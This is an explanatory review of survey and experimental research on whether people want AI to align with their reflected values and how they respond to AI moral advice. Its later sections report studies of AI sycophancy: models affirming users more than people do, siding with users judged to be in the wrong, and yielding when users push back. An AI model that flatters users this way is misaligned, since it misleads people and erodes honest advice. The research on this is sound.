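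In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe, working under the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, ran three surveys on the subject, each with about 1,000 online participants in the United States. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports the first two. All three surveys took place before ChatGPT's public release that November, so few participants can have talked to a capable chatbot.

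### How far people expect their own views to change

The first survey covered eight contested topics, including abortion, incest, eating meat and closing borders. About 20 percent of participants strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. More than 80 percent thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change their mind about a given moral belief within ten years. Most also said their views on most of the topics had not changed over the previous ten years.

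Many said that new facts would not change their minds either. Most of those who did not think abortion was immoral said they would keep that view even if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. This need not be stubbornness, since someone who bases the right to abortion on a woman's control over her own body can consistently think that the fetus's consciousness does not settle the matter. To find the facts people cared about most, the researchers had asked earlier participants to answer in their own words, but the researchers accept that they may have missed what some beliefs were based on.

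Psychologists have found that people are poor at forecasts of this kind. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and preferences (*The end of history illusion*, 2013). At every age from 18 to 68, people reported having changed a lot over the past decade and expected to change relatively little over the next.

Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, found a similar pattern in the political attitudes of 468 American students. One group recalled their views from five years earlier, and another predicted their views five years ahead. The first group reported more change than the second on abortion, gay marriage and every other topic except universal healthcare. But the students were 20 years old on average, and people may really change more between 15 and 20 than between 20 and 25. In a second experiment, with 282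 students, prompting them to think about how their views had already changed did not reliably make them expect more change. Students who most strongly preferred one party's voters to the other's expected the least change in their views on social issues.

Older adults may be closer to the truth when they predict stability. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that studies following people for short periods have found that lasting change in attitudes and values is rare after the early years. Longer studies, however, increasingly suggest that major life transitions can still change them.

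However, these forecasts only show that most people don't expect ten more years of ordinary life to change their views, not that they would reject the verdict of idealised reflection. A person could correctly predict that they will still approve of abortion in ten years and also accept that a century of careful thought would change their mind.

### Support for seven ways of deciding

The researchers asked participants how far they agreed that a good social policy is one that:

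- a representative body of the people creates, such as an elected government;
- a team of world-class experts creates;
- maximises happiness;
- most people consent to;
- the participant's friends and family agree with;
- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time;
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree.

Hobbhahn and his colleagues call these reflection mechanisms, although maximising happiness is a standard for judging policies and not a procedure for choosing them.

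Participants rated all seven in four scenarios. The first gave no details. The second described a future society in which everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, is better educated than today's professors, has all their physical needs met, considers every perspective and wants to find the best solution. In the third, the same society reached the opposite of the participant's own moral belief, and in the fourth, it did so on abortion.

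On average, participants agreed with all seven mechanisms in the first scenario, though they were closer to neutral about experts and about friends and family. Agreement rose for the ideal society, fell when that society contradicted the participant, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Average agreement on abortion was still positive for every mechanism except friends and family. When participants had to pick a favourite, they tended to choose democracy.

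These averages combine people who care a great deal about abortion with people who do not. The average could be just above neutral even if a large minority rejected the verdict outright, and the people most likely to reject it are those who would fight hardest to stop an AI from acting on it.

The description of the ideal society also accounts for much of why participants are persuaded. Once they accept that the people deciding are wiser than anyone alive and want the best solution, they can hardly say that the resulting policy would be bad. Nobody gets that assurance in real life, so people have to judge for themselves whether a process was good, and they may do so partly by looking at its conclusion.

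The second survey suggests that they do. Agreement fell when the researchers told participants that the decision-makers had different political or moral views from theirs, reminded them that people have flaws, or specified that the mechanism would contradict them on abortion. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people's support for a mechanism depends on how much they trust the decision-makers and like the result.

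### The expectation of being proved right

In the first survey, the vast majority of participants expected the mechanisms to produce results a bit closer to their own views. Most also rated themselves average or better for how long and how deeply they had thought about moral questions. If people accept reflection because they expect it to support their views, their acceptance doesn't show that they would accept a verdict they disagreed with.

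Other research has found the same confidence. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics and how they expected public opinion to change. On abortion, 81 percent predicted a shift towards their own side. This included 91 percent of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, but only 47 percent of those who wanted it to be harder.

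The researchers also asked people in four other countries whether most of their fellow citizens would be politically left, right or in the middle in 20 years. If respondents had answered at random, about a third would have picked their own position. The share who did was 73 percent in Japan, 68 percent in China, 60 percent in the United Kingdom and 45 percent in the Netherlands, where the pattern was not statistically significant.

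This confidence seems to be stronger when people think their opinion is objectively correct. Rogers and colleagues had some participants write about why a sensible person might prefer the same type of phone as they did, and others about why one might prefer the rival type. The first group came to see their preference as more objective, and 85 percent of them expected it to become the more popular one, compared with 70 percent of the second group. Phone preferences are very different from moral views, but if the result carries over, people who believe in moral truth should be especially confident that reflection will lead others to agree with them.

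An opponent and a supporter of abortion could then both agree to let a wise society decide, each confident that it would side with them. At least one of them would be disappointed, and might conclude that the society was not wise.

Hobbhahn and his colleagues have two replies. The first is that although participants who expected a mechanism to favour their views supported it more, the correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in support. This evidence is weaker than it seems. When nearly everyone expects to be proved right, expectations vary too little to correlate strongly with support, even if the shared expectation is what made the mechanisms popular.

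Their better reply is that average support stayed positive even when they told participants to assume that the mechanism had contradicted them. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which people support reflection only because they expect it to agree with them. But the participants were only imagining that it had contradicted them, and some may not have taken the assumption seriously. A person who is certain that any wise society would allow abortion may find it hard to imagine one that doesn't.

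The researchers also see an advantage in each side's confidence that it will be proved right. They suggest that believers of different religions could happily agree to let God settle what an AI should do, because each expects God to take their side. Such an agreement could matter a good deal if it kept rival groups from racing to build an AI with their own values. However, it would be most secure before anyone knew God's answer, and an AI that acts on the results of reflection has to produce an answer.

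### A tendency to agree

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes experiments in which this tendency raised the estimated prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50 percent. Some respondents also answer insincerely. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Pew Research Center, 2020) estimated that about 4 to 7 percent of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and found that they tended to give positive answers.

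Hobbhahn and Landgrebe recruited through a service that uses attention checks, but according to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), trap questions and automated screening improved data quality only somewhat.

The researchers recognised this danger, so in the second survey they reversed the order of the answer options for some participants and asked others to rate how good the results would be instead of how much they agreed. Neither change made much difference. This is reassuring about the question format, but less so about the bias, because someone inclined to give positive answers can do so on either scale. A stronger test would give half the participants the opposite statement, for example that long thought tends to produce bad policies, and see whether they disagreed.

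Agreement bias matters most for the claim that support stayed positive, because average support on abortion was close to neutral and even slightly inflated ratings could have kept it positive. It matters much less for comparisons, because a general habit of agreeing can't explain why people preferred one mechanism to another or why support dropped when the decision-makers changed.

The sample is a further limitation. The participants were American online workers, who were not representative of the country and, the researchers think, may have been better educated than average. The researchers also expect that the results might differ in other cultures.

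### Putting AIs in charge

The first survey did not ask about AI, but in their original online report the researchers took it to indicate that people would "likely" support aligning AIs to the results of a reflection mechanism. The workshop paper says only that people "may" support this.

In the second survey, the researchers described a future in which all the decision-makers were "benevolent AIs". Like the people in the ideal society, these AIs were much smarter than anyone today, considered every perspective and wanted the best solution. Participants agreed with the mechanisms much less than they had when humans were deciding.

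Hobbhahn and Landgrebe attribute this drop to trust, because they think the two scenarios differed only in who made the decisions. But in the human version everyone is wise, so the people who live under a policy are as wise as the people who make it, and may be the same people. In the AI version no human decides anything. Someone could object to that and still welcome an AI that worked out what humans would conclude and left the decision to them. The two versions also appeared in different surveys, but participants in both gave similar answers to the reworded questions, so differences between the samples probably don't explain such a large drop.

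Hobbhahn and Landgrebe take the result to mean that people will hand power to a mechanism as long as trustworthy humans control it. They also think it strengthens the case for AIs that arrive at values as humans do, and for explaining to the public how AIs make decisions. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second assumes that people would trust an AI more if it reasoned as humans do, which the survey did not test. Participants may have wanted humans to do the reflecting, even if an AI could imitate human reflection well.

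The third survey gave AI smaller roles. Participants considered a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee, all smarter than people and very good at following the intent of their instructions. The researchers needed five trial runs before the answers showed that people understood what kind of AI they meant. They then asked participants which instructions each AI should have, and how much they would trust an AI with those instructions. Overall, the five options ranked as follows:

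| Instruction | Rank |
|---|---|
| Consider many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society | 1 |
| Ask a wide range of people what they prefer | 2–3 (roughly tied) |
| Do what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think | 2–3 (roughly tied) |
| Follow only the values of its users | 4 |
| Follow whatever instructions the company that made it wants | 5 |

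Of everything in the surveys, the instruction about long thought comes closest to idealised values. An AI that followed it would act on a prediction of what its users would conclude after reflection, without the users having to reflect. Participants preferred this to an AI that simply followed its users' values, which seems at first to support the alignment proposals.

A less encouraging explanation is that participants may have been thinking of other users, some of them foolish or malicious, because the questions were about "the people using the assistant". Following users' values was fairly popular except when the AI was a government adviser, whose work affects everyone. People may like the idea of an AI improving on a stranger's values before acting on them, but be less keen for it to improve on their own.

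The most popular instruction leaves the AI to judge what is best for society, regardless of what any person would conclude after reflection. This seems to conflict with the second survey, where participants disliked AIs making society's decisions. The AI's role may explain the difference, since an assistant or adviser works for someone who can ignore it, while the AIs in the second survey were in charge. The wording probably helped too, because few people will object to "the best societal outcome" and "whatever the company wants" is easy to object to. Later studies have more directly asked people who have used such systems about their trust in AI moral advice.

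### Accepting a policy without changing one's mind

The mechanisms in the first two surveys settle disagreements between people about social policy. A woman who thinks abortion is wrong can accept that a fair vote should decide the law, lose the vote, and still think abortion is wrong. This would explain how participants could say that new facts would not change their minds and also support a mechanism that ruled against them. The researchers did not ask whether participants would come to believe what the wise society had concluded, as they would have to if they treated its verdict as a correction of their own views.

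Several of the mechanisms cannot resolve a contradiction within one person. A majority vote would not show the hospital administrator whether, on reflection, she thinks that age never matters or that the younger patient should get the kidney. Thinking for a long time or listening to a debate might. The popularity of long thought is therefore the most relevant finding of the first survey. But participants were agreeing that long thought produces good policy, and the statement did not specify whether people would do the thinking themselves or leave it to someone else, such as an AI.

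People can also approve of a procedure in advance and then not act on what it implies. In the lottery experiments, when participants' choices broke a rule they had wanted to follow, they changed those choices less than half the time.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them? (2024)* comes closer to testing what happens when people go through a process of reflection. The researchers asked 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, to work out which values an AI should use when responding to people about contentious subjects such as abortion. The median participant took 15 minutes. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph" of 85 values, with 100 links showing which values participants considered wiser in a given situation. They report that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values the AI should use even though they disagreed about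 abortion, and that 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking.

The process produced this agreement partly by avoiding conflicts between values. It looked for the values behind opposing political slogans, and those values might not conflict. In the few cases where it could not recommend one value over another, it left the choice to the AI. Participants could therefore agree on how an AI should help someone considering an abortion without accepting any verdict on whether abortion is wrong.

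## Do people say they want moral guidance from an AI?

In the 2022 surveys, people supported the reflection mechanisms less when AIs made the decisions, but an AI could also give moral advice without making the decisions. Philosophers call such a system an *artificial moral advisor*, and they proposed designs for one several years before ChatGPT. Psychologists have since studied whether people trust, follow and seek out an AI's moral advice. They do not appear to have asked whether people would want an AI to find or remove the contradictions in their moral views.

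### Two designs

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed the best-known design for an AI moral advisor in 2018. As Liu, Moore and colleagues describe it in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), the user would first tell the system which moral principles they accept. The system would then gather information about the user's situation, work out what those principles require, and give advice in the form "if these are your principles then you ought to do x". It would favour nobody unless told to, have no emotions, and always give the same advice for the same principles and situation. Experts would set some limits in advance, so that it could not recommend killing or stealing, whatever the user believed.

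A hospital administrator who entered the principle that age never matters would be told that the 80-year-old patient has as good a claim to the kidney as the 20-year-old. Following this advice would make her decisions consistent with her principle, but she might need to change the principle instead. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that unwelcome advice will lead people to reconsider their principles, though the design doesn't require them to. For example, someone who wants to be more altruistic might be told that they should give away most of their disposable income, and then reconsider how altruistic they want to be.

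Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that such an advisor makes its user too passive. The user can accept or reject the advice without understanding how it follows from their values, and may get worse at moral thinking for lack of practice. Lara and Deckers prefer a *Socratic assistant*, which questions the user and leaves the conclusions to them. It might point out the administrator's inconsistency by asking how her view about age fits with her view about the kidney. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would instead propose a way to resolve the inconsistency, always in favour of the principle.

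### The objection that values don't stay fixed

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor needs principles that stay the same from one decision to the next, but Liu and colleagues argue that people don't have such principles. A person's values can shift over years or after a single event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. They also vary with the situation, because people notice different features of a case at different times. On this account, people construct their values as they need them, so they could never enter a true, unbiased set into the advisor. Users could update their principles when their views changed, but they might not notice the change until they had already acted on outdated advice.

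Liu and colleagues also think this variation is useful, because it helps people respond to situations that no principle anticipated. For example, when blaming someone, people care a lot about what that person caused, intended and could control, but when giving praise they care more about the motive. Blame mainly serves to punish, while praise serves to build relationships. Many people assume that praise and blame should mirror each other, and might ask an advisor to even them out. If Liu and colleagues are right, people can sincerely want a kind of consistency that would not suit them.

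The answers to the repeated questions about kidney patients only partly support the objection. Few people were perfectly consistent, but most people rarely departed from their usual choices, so an advisor would have something fairly steady to work from. Flexibility can also be useful, but nobody benefits from choosing differently in the disease problem because the wording mentions deaths instead of survivors.

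Chatbots avoid the narrowest version of the objection, because users can describe a situation in ordinary language without first listing their principles. The harder problem is that when a user says something that conflicts with what they said last month, the system still has to go by one of the two statements or ask the user. This is less of a problem for the Socratic assistant, because it can ask.

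### What people say when asked

The closest poll question was about purpose rather than morality. Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026) reports the company's March 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults. Respondents considered using AI to help clarify their sense of purpose, and said whether they agreed that "the result would still feel like my own". About 22 percent agreed, 45 percent disagreed and 33 percent were neutral. Of all respondents, 25 percent strongly disagreed and 3 percent strongly agreed.

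Since survey respondents tend to agree with statements, the poll probably didn't understate agreement by much. The disagreement is harder to interpret. Some people may dislike AI in general, or find it hard to imagine using it for this purpose. Others may think the result would be useful even if it didn't feel like their own, as a doctor's diagnosis can be.

Ownership matters more for the alignment proposals than for a diagnosis, because the proposals' appeal rests on the idea that idealised values still belong to the person. The poll also described an AI that only helped people clarify something. People who doubt that the result would feel like their own would presumably have greater doubts about values an AI worked out without them.

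Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany what mattered to them when choosing an AI service. They ran the survey in March 2024. Respondents rated four features from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important), with these average results:

| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
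| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safeguards against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive societal values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in both countries rated encouraging positive values as the least important of the four features, though still above the midpoint of the scale. This is weak evidence of resistance to moral guidance. The question was about an AI that presents an aspirational view of society to everyone, and a person could dislike that and still want private help with their own views. It also didn't specify whose idea of "positive" the AI would promote. People who used AI more often rated all four features as more important, and the link was strongest for encouraging positive values. Familiarity with AI may make people more comfortable with it promoting values, or people who are comfortable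 with AI may use it more.

### Who asks an AI for moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports two studies from March and September 2025 that asked a total of 695 Americans how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot and how interested they were in getting it. The researchers mainly wanted to know who asks, and they found that religious people ask more often. The correlation between religious behaviour (praying and attending services) and asking an AI for moral advice was 0.31 in one study and 0.33 in the other, so religious behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. The results for interest were similar.

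This is surprising, because religious institutions have been wary of AI. Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating it as an oracle, and Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" but removed the clerical title within two days after a public backlash.

The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek more moral advice in general. Those who prayed and attended services more often also turned more to 13 other sources unrelated to religion or AI, and this accounted for most of the link. They were also more willing to regard chatbots as moral authorities, which accounted for a smaller part. The study measured everything at the same time, so it can't show that religion causes any of this.

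Religious participants were also more likely to believe that moral questions have objective answers, but this belief did not help explain why they consulted AI.

Someone who asks for moral advice usually wants help with a decision. A person might ask a chatbot whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, without wanting to discuss whether their own views on honesty are consistent. The people who most want moral advice from an AI may therefore not be the ones who most want help making their values consistent.

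### The same advice from a human and an AI

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies of trust in moral advisors, with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 people read about dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. They gave their own judgment, then read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI. The wording was otherwise almost identical.

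Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and put more blame on people who followed its advice. A second study, with 1,030 people, had the same results. Participants still tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale, so the results reflect a preference for humans more than a rejection of AI.

Even people who agreed with the AI's recommendation were less confident that they would agree with it next time than they would have been with a human. Myers and Everett think people suspect that good advice from an AI is a fluke. If so, an AI could not earn their trust just by giving them the answer they already favoured.

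Trust also depended on the kind of advice. Some advisors were utilitarian, recommending whatever had the best consequences, and others appealed to duties such as the duty not to kill. Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less when the killing was a direct means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. Utilitarian advisors were trusted more when the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas into a room with only one person in it. In those cases, 70 percent of participants themselves favoured the sacrifice.

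Much of this is because people trust advisors who share their opinion. But after the researchers adjusted for agreement, participants still trusted advisors somewhat less if they endorsed killing, even when the death was a side effect. The second study also included dilemmas about helping, such as whether to give to a malaria charity or help a child at your son's school get a guide dog. Participants again trusted the utilitarian advisors less, but here disagreement with the advice explained the difference.

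Utilitarianism is the best-known attempt to derive every moral verdict from a single principle, so these results are discouraging for an AI that tried to systematise people's values that way. However, in the second study, once the researchers adjusted for agreement, endorsing direct harm reduced trust in human advisors more than in AIs. Participants expected AIs to be utilitarian and may have held it against them less. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore be useful for raising options that a person would be reluctant to mention.

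### Do people want a consistent advisor?

The last two studies come closer to the subject of moral inconsistency. In the larger, 377 people read about James, whose office a masked man has filled with explosives. The man will call off the explosion only if James kills a randomly chosen colleague, which would save the other five. In one variant, a woman called Julie faces the same choice, and in another there are about 1,000 people to save. Participants saw how four advisors answered and rated their trust in each:

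| Advisor | James, five lives | Julie, five lives | James, 1,000 lives | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always against killing | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always in favour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Responds to the number of lives | No | No | Yes | Middle |
| Responds to who is deciding | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisors more than ones who change their minds, even for good reasons. The results only partly support this. Trust in the advisor who always favoured killing did not differ significantly from trust in the one whose advice changed with the number of lives at stake. Participants did trust the advisor who always opposed killing more than the one whose advice changed, although they agreed with the two about equally. They may have valued that advisor's consistency, or they may have distrusted anyone who would ever recommend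 killing.

The advisor who responded to the number of lives was consistent, since someone can believe without contradiction that 1,000 lives can justify something that five cannot. If participants rated this advisor lower because its answer changed, they wanted the same answer every time, which is closer to the predictability that the Preference for Consistency scale measures than to coherent moral views. The low trust in the advisor who treated James and Julie differently is better evidence that people dislike real inconsistency in an advisor, but it doesn't show that they want an advisor to resolve their own inconsistencies.

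Participants gave these trust ratings before the researchers mentioned AI. They then learned that at least one of the advisors was an AI and guessed which. Of the participants, 48.5 percent thought the advisor who always favoured killing was the most likely to be an AI. Participants most often chose the advisor who always refused as the most likely to be human.

### Distrusting an AI and following it

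People who say they trust an AI less may still do what it recommends. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this in three British studies using more ordinary dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the advice, some of which recommended the selfish option and some the altruistic one.

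In the first study, 189 people read this advice, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a fictional philosopher, Frederick Shields. On a 100-point scale, answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The stated source didn't significantly change this effect or how good people thought the advice was. But they rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also found, in an earlier experiment with trolley dilemmas, that advice labelled as ChatGPT's influenced people as much as the same advice labelled as a human's. The stated source seems to affect what people say about an advisor more than whether they follow the advice.

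In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after seeing its advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless for half of them. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance. People rated this chatbot far lower than the good one, but the researchers had prepared the advice on the dilemma in advance, and it was about as persuasive coming from either chatbot. Selfish and altruistic versions of the advice moved answers about 24 points apart among people who had used the good chatbot and about 29 points among those who had used the bad one, a difference that was not significant.

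In the third study, 663 people used the good chatbot and then received selfish advice accompanied by one of three things: sensible reasons, a neutral description of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. Advice with only the neutral description made answers about 7 points more selfish, and sensible reasons did not have a significantly larger effect. Absurd reasons backfired, making answers about 7 points more altruistic.

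Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. This worries them because many philosophers think people should reach moral views through their own understanding. Someone who believes eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so seems to be missing something, even if the friend is right.

The third study doesn't quite establish deference. The reason for selling the laptop online is obvious, and the neutral description repeated it by mentioning the higher price. A bare recommendation may have prompted people to give that reason more weight, in which case they were acting on the reason rather than deferring to the AI. A dilemma in which the AI's reasons were not obvious would be a better test. Participants mostly said that the advice had not affected their answers, but people don't always know what has influenced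 them.

Either way, saying they distrust the AI does little to protect people from its moral influence. Their changed answers also don't show that they wanted the influence, because the researchers gave them the advice without asking whether they would like any. Nobody in these studies had a free conversation with the AI about the dilemma, so separate evidence is needed on what happens in real conversations.

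### Deciding what is right and checking compliance

People may be more comfortable with an AI that enforces moral rules than with one that makes moral decisions. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, told participants about companies that had appointed either an AI or a human executive to check that the business followed ethical standards, and described the work identically in both cases. In the first experiment, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy the company's athletic shoes. The average was 4.88 out of 7 when an AI did the checking and 4.53 when an executive did. The result held among 396 Australian students who read about companies selling milk or T-shirts.

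In a third experiment, about a bank, 299 people also judged whether the checking was appropriate. The gap was wider, at 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the executive. Participants attributed fewer ulterior motives to the AI, which partly explained why they preferred it.

The comparison favoured the AI because the researchers deliberately made the human's conflict of interest clear. Participants read that the company paid its executives according to its profits, so the person checking its ethics stood to lose money by finding a problem. An independent inspector might have done as well as the AI. The advisors in Myers and Everett's studies had no such conflict, which may partly explain why people preferred humans there. Participants' intention to buy the company's shoes is also an indirect measure of whether they approved of its ethics officer.

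Still, the distinction between making rules and applying them suggests that people might accept the part of Giubilini and Savulescu's design in which the AI holds users to principles they chose themselves. It gives less reason to think they would accept an AI that revises those principles. It is also unclear whether people who like to see a company scrutinized would welcome the same scrutiny of themselves. They have reason to suspect an executive with a bonus at stake, but they are less likely to suspect themselves, especially as they notice inconsistencies in other people's moral judgments more readily than in their own.

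## How do people respond when an AI discusses right and wrong with them?

The people who took an AI's advice about selling a laptop were reading text that researchers had prepared. In ordinary use, a chatbot responds to what people tell it about their own lives, and it tends to take their side. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when an AI agrees with or flatters users more than the facts warrant. An AI that pointed out contradictions in people's moral views would often have to disagree with them, so their reactions to agreement and criticism give some indication of whether they would want such an AI.

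### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of eleven AI models with those of people. The models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the test cases were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of them.

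The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot. This is how much difference affirmation made, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying its stated source (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
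|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three, and its effects are the smallest. The confidence interval for its effect on willingness to repair the relationship runs from 0.22 to 0.75 points, so the true effect could be slight or moderate. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but that belief did not increase the reply's influence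 on their judgment.

These results may exaggerate people's taste for agreement, so they may be less discouraging than they look for an AI that points out contradictions. The chatbot that did not affirm participants told them they had behaved badly, and Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. They therefore can't tell how much affirmation raised people's confidence and how much criticism lowered it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but this result suggests that criticism accounted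 for some of the difference they found.

Telling someone they behaved badly also differs from showing them that they have contradicted themselves. If a chatbot tells a woman she was wrong to miss her brother's wedding, it is applying a standard she may not share. She might find it fairer, or more annoying, if the chatbot instead applied her own standard by reminding her how angry she was when he missed her wedding.

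Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing this by having 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled AIs. One was sycophantic, one was neutral, and the third, a challenging AI, had instructions to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. When participants chose which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that its advice was objective.

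These choices differ from what other people had said they wanted from AI in a separate study by the same researchers. In that study, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be when they discussed a personal problem. They cared much less about getting sympathy and validation from an AI than from someone close to them, but they wanted practical advice about equally from both. The choice among the three AIs may better reflect what people want, or it may just reflect what is pleasant for three exchanges. Either way, 45 percent of participants preferred an AI that did not take their side.

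### How much agreement is enough

People do not seem to want an AI to agree with them more and more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 200 people discussed policy questions with an AI, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and a similar number got feedback on their emails. Each person used one of four versions of the same model. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and point out problems in the user's reasoning, while remaining respectful. People rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version.

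But the two versions instructed to be sycophantic did not get better ratings than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already fairly agreeable. On one standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the objective version and 90 percent for the most sycophantic. Participants in the policy discussions changed their opinions at about the same rate with every version, though the objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave them less confident. People who want an AI to test their views should probably expect to lose some confidence, but they might not enjoy it.

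*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers some reassurance about the effects of sycophancy. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included dividing money with a stranger and contributing to a common fund. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI, which gave them 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the AI than if they had not. The researchers found no significant difference between moral decisions and others.

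Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect flattery from an AI and correct for it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments the AI mentions. When they made the AI more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. People may also have been less willing to use it again, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so the two sets of results can both be right. An agreeable chatbot may leave people surer of themselves than a critical one would, but no surer than they would have been alone. The decisions also differed, since most people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a relative than in dividing money in an experiment. People apparently accept some opposing considerations from an AI that broadly supports them. They might therefore tolerate an AI that occasionally mentions a contradiction, even if they would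 avoid one designed to find contradictions.

Some users argue with an AI's advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot what to do in their own lives. By its automatic measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Users pushed back in 21 percent of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where users pushed back and 9 percent of those where they did not. Some of these users may have been correcting a mistake rather than seeking flattery. Still, the figures suggest that an AI trying to point out a contradiction would often face an argument, which it could easily end by giving in.

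### Asking for a verdict

Other users want the AI to tell them what to think. In Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. One of their categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which users hand moral judgments over to the AI, so that its values might displace their own. It has four levels:

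- **None:** the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild:** the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion about values but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly treats the AI as a judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it to say whether they are a good person.
- **Severe:** the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI, for example by saying that they trust only its ethical guidance.

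Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. In moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked directly for a moral verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer. Most often they wanted a judgment on someone else, such as a partner, and Claude sometimes called that person toxic or manipulative.

"Potential" here means that the researchers measured the opportunity for an AI's values to replace a user's, not how often this happened. They found no case of this happening in the main sample, but they could only have recognised one if the user had said so in the same conversation. The classification is also approximate. The AI classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but that is not a very demanding standard on a four-level scale.

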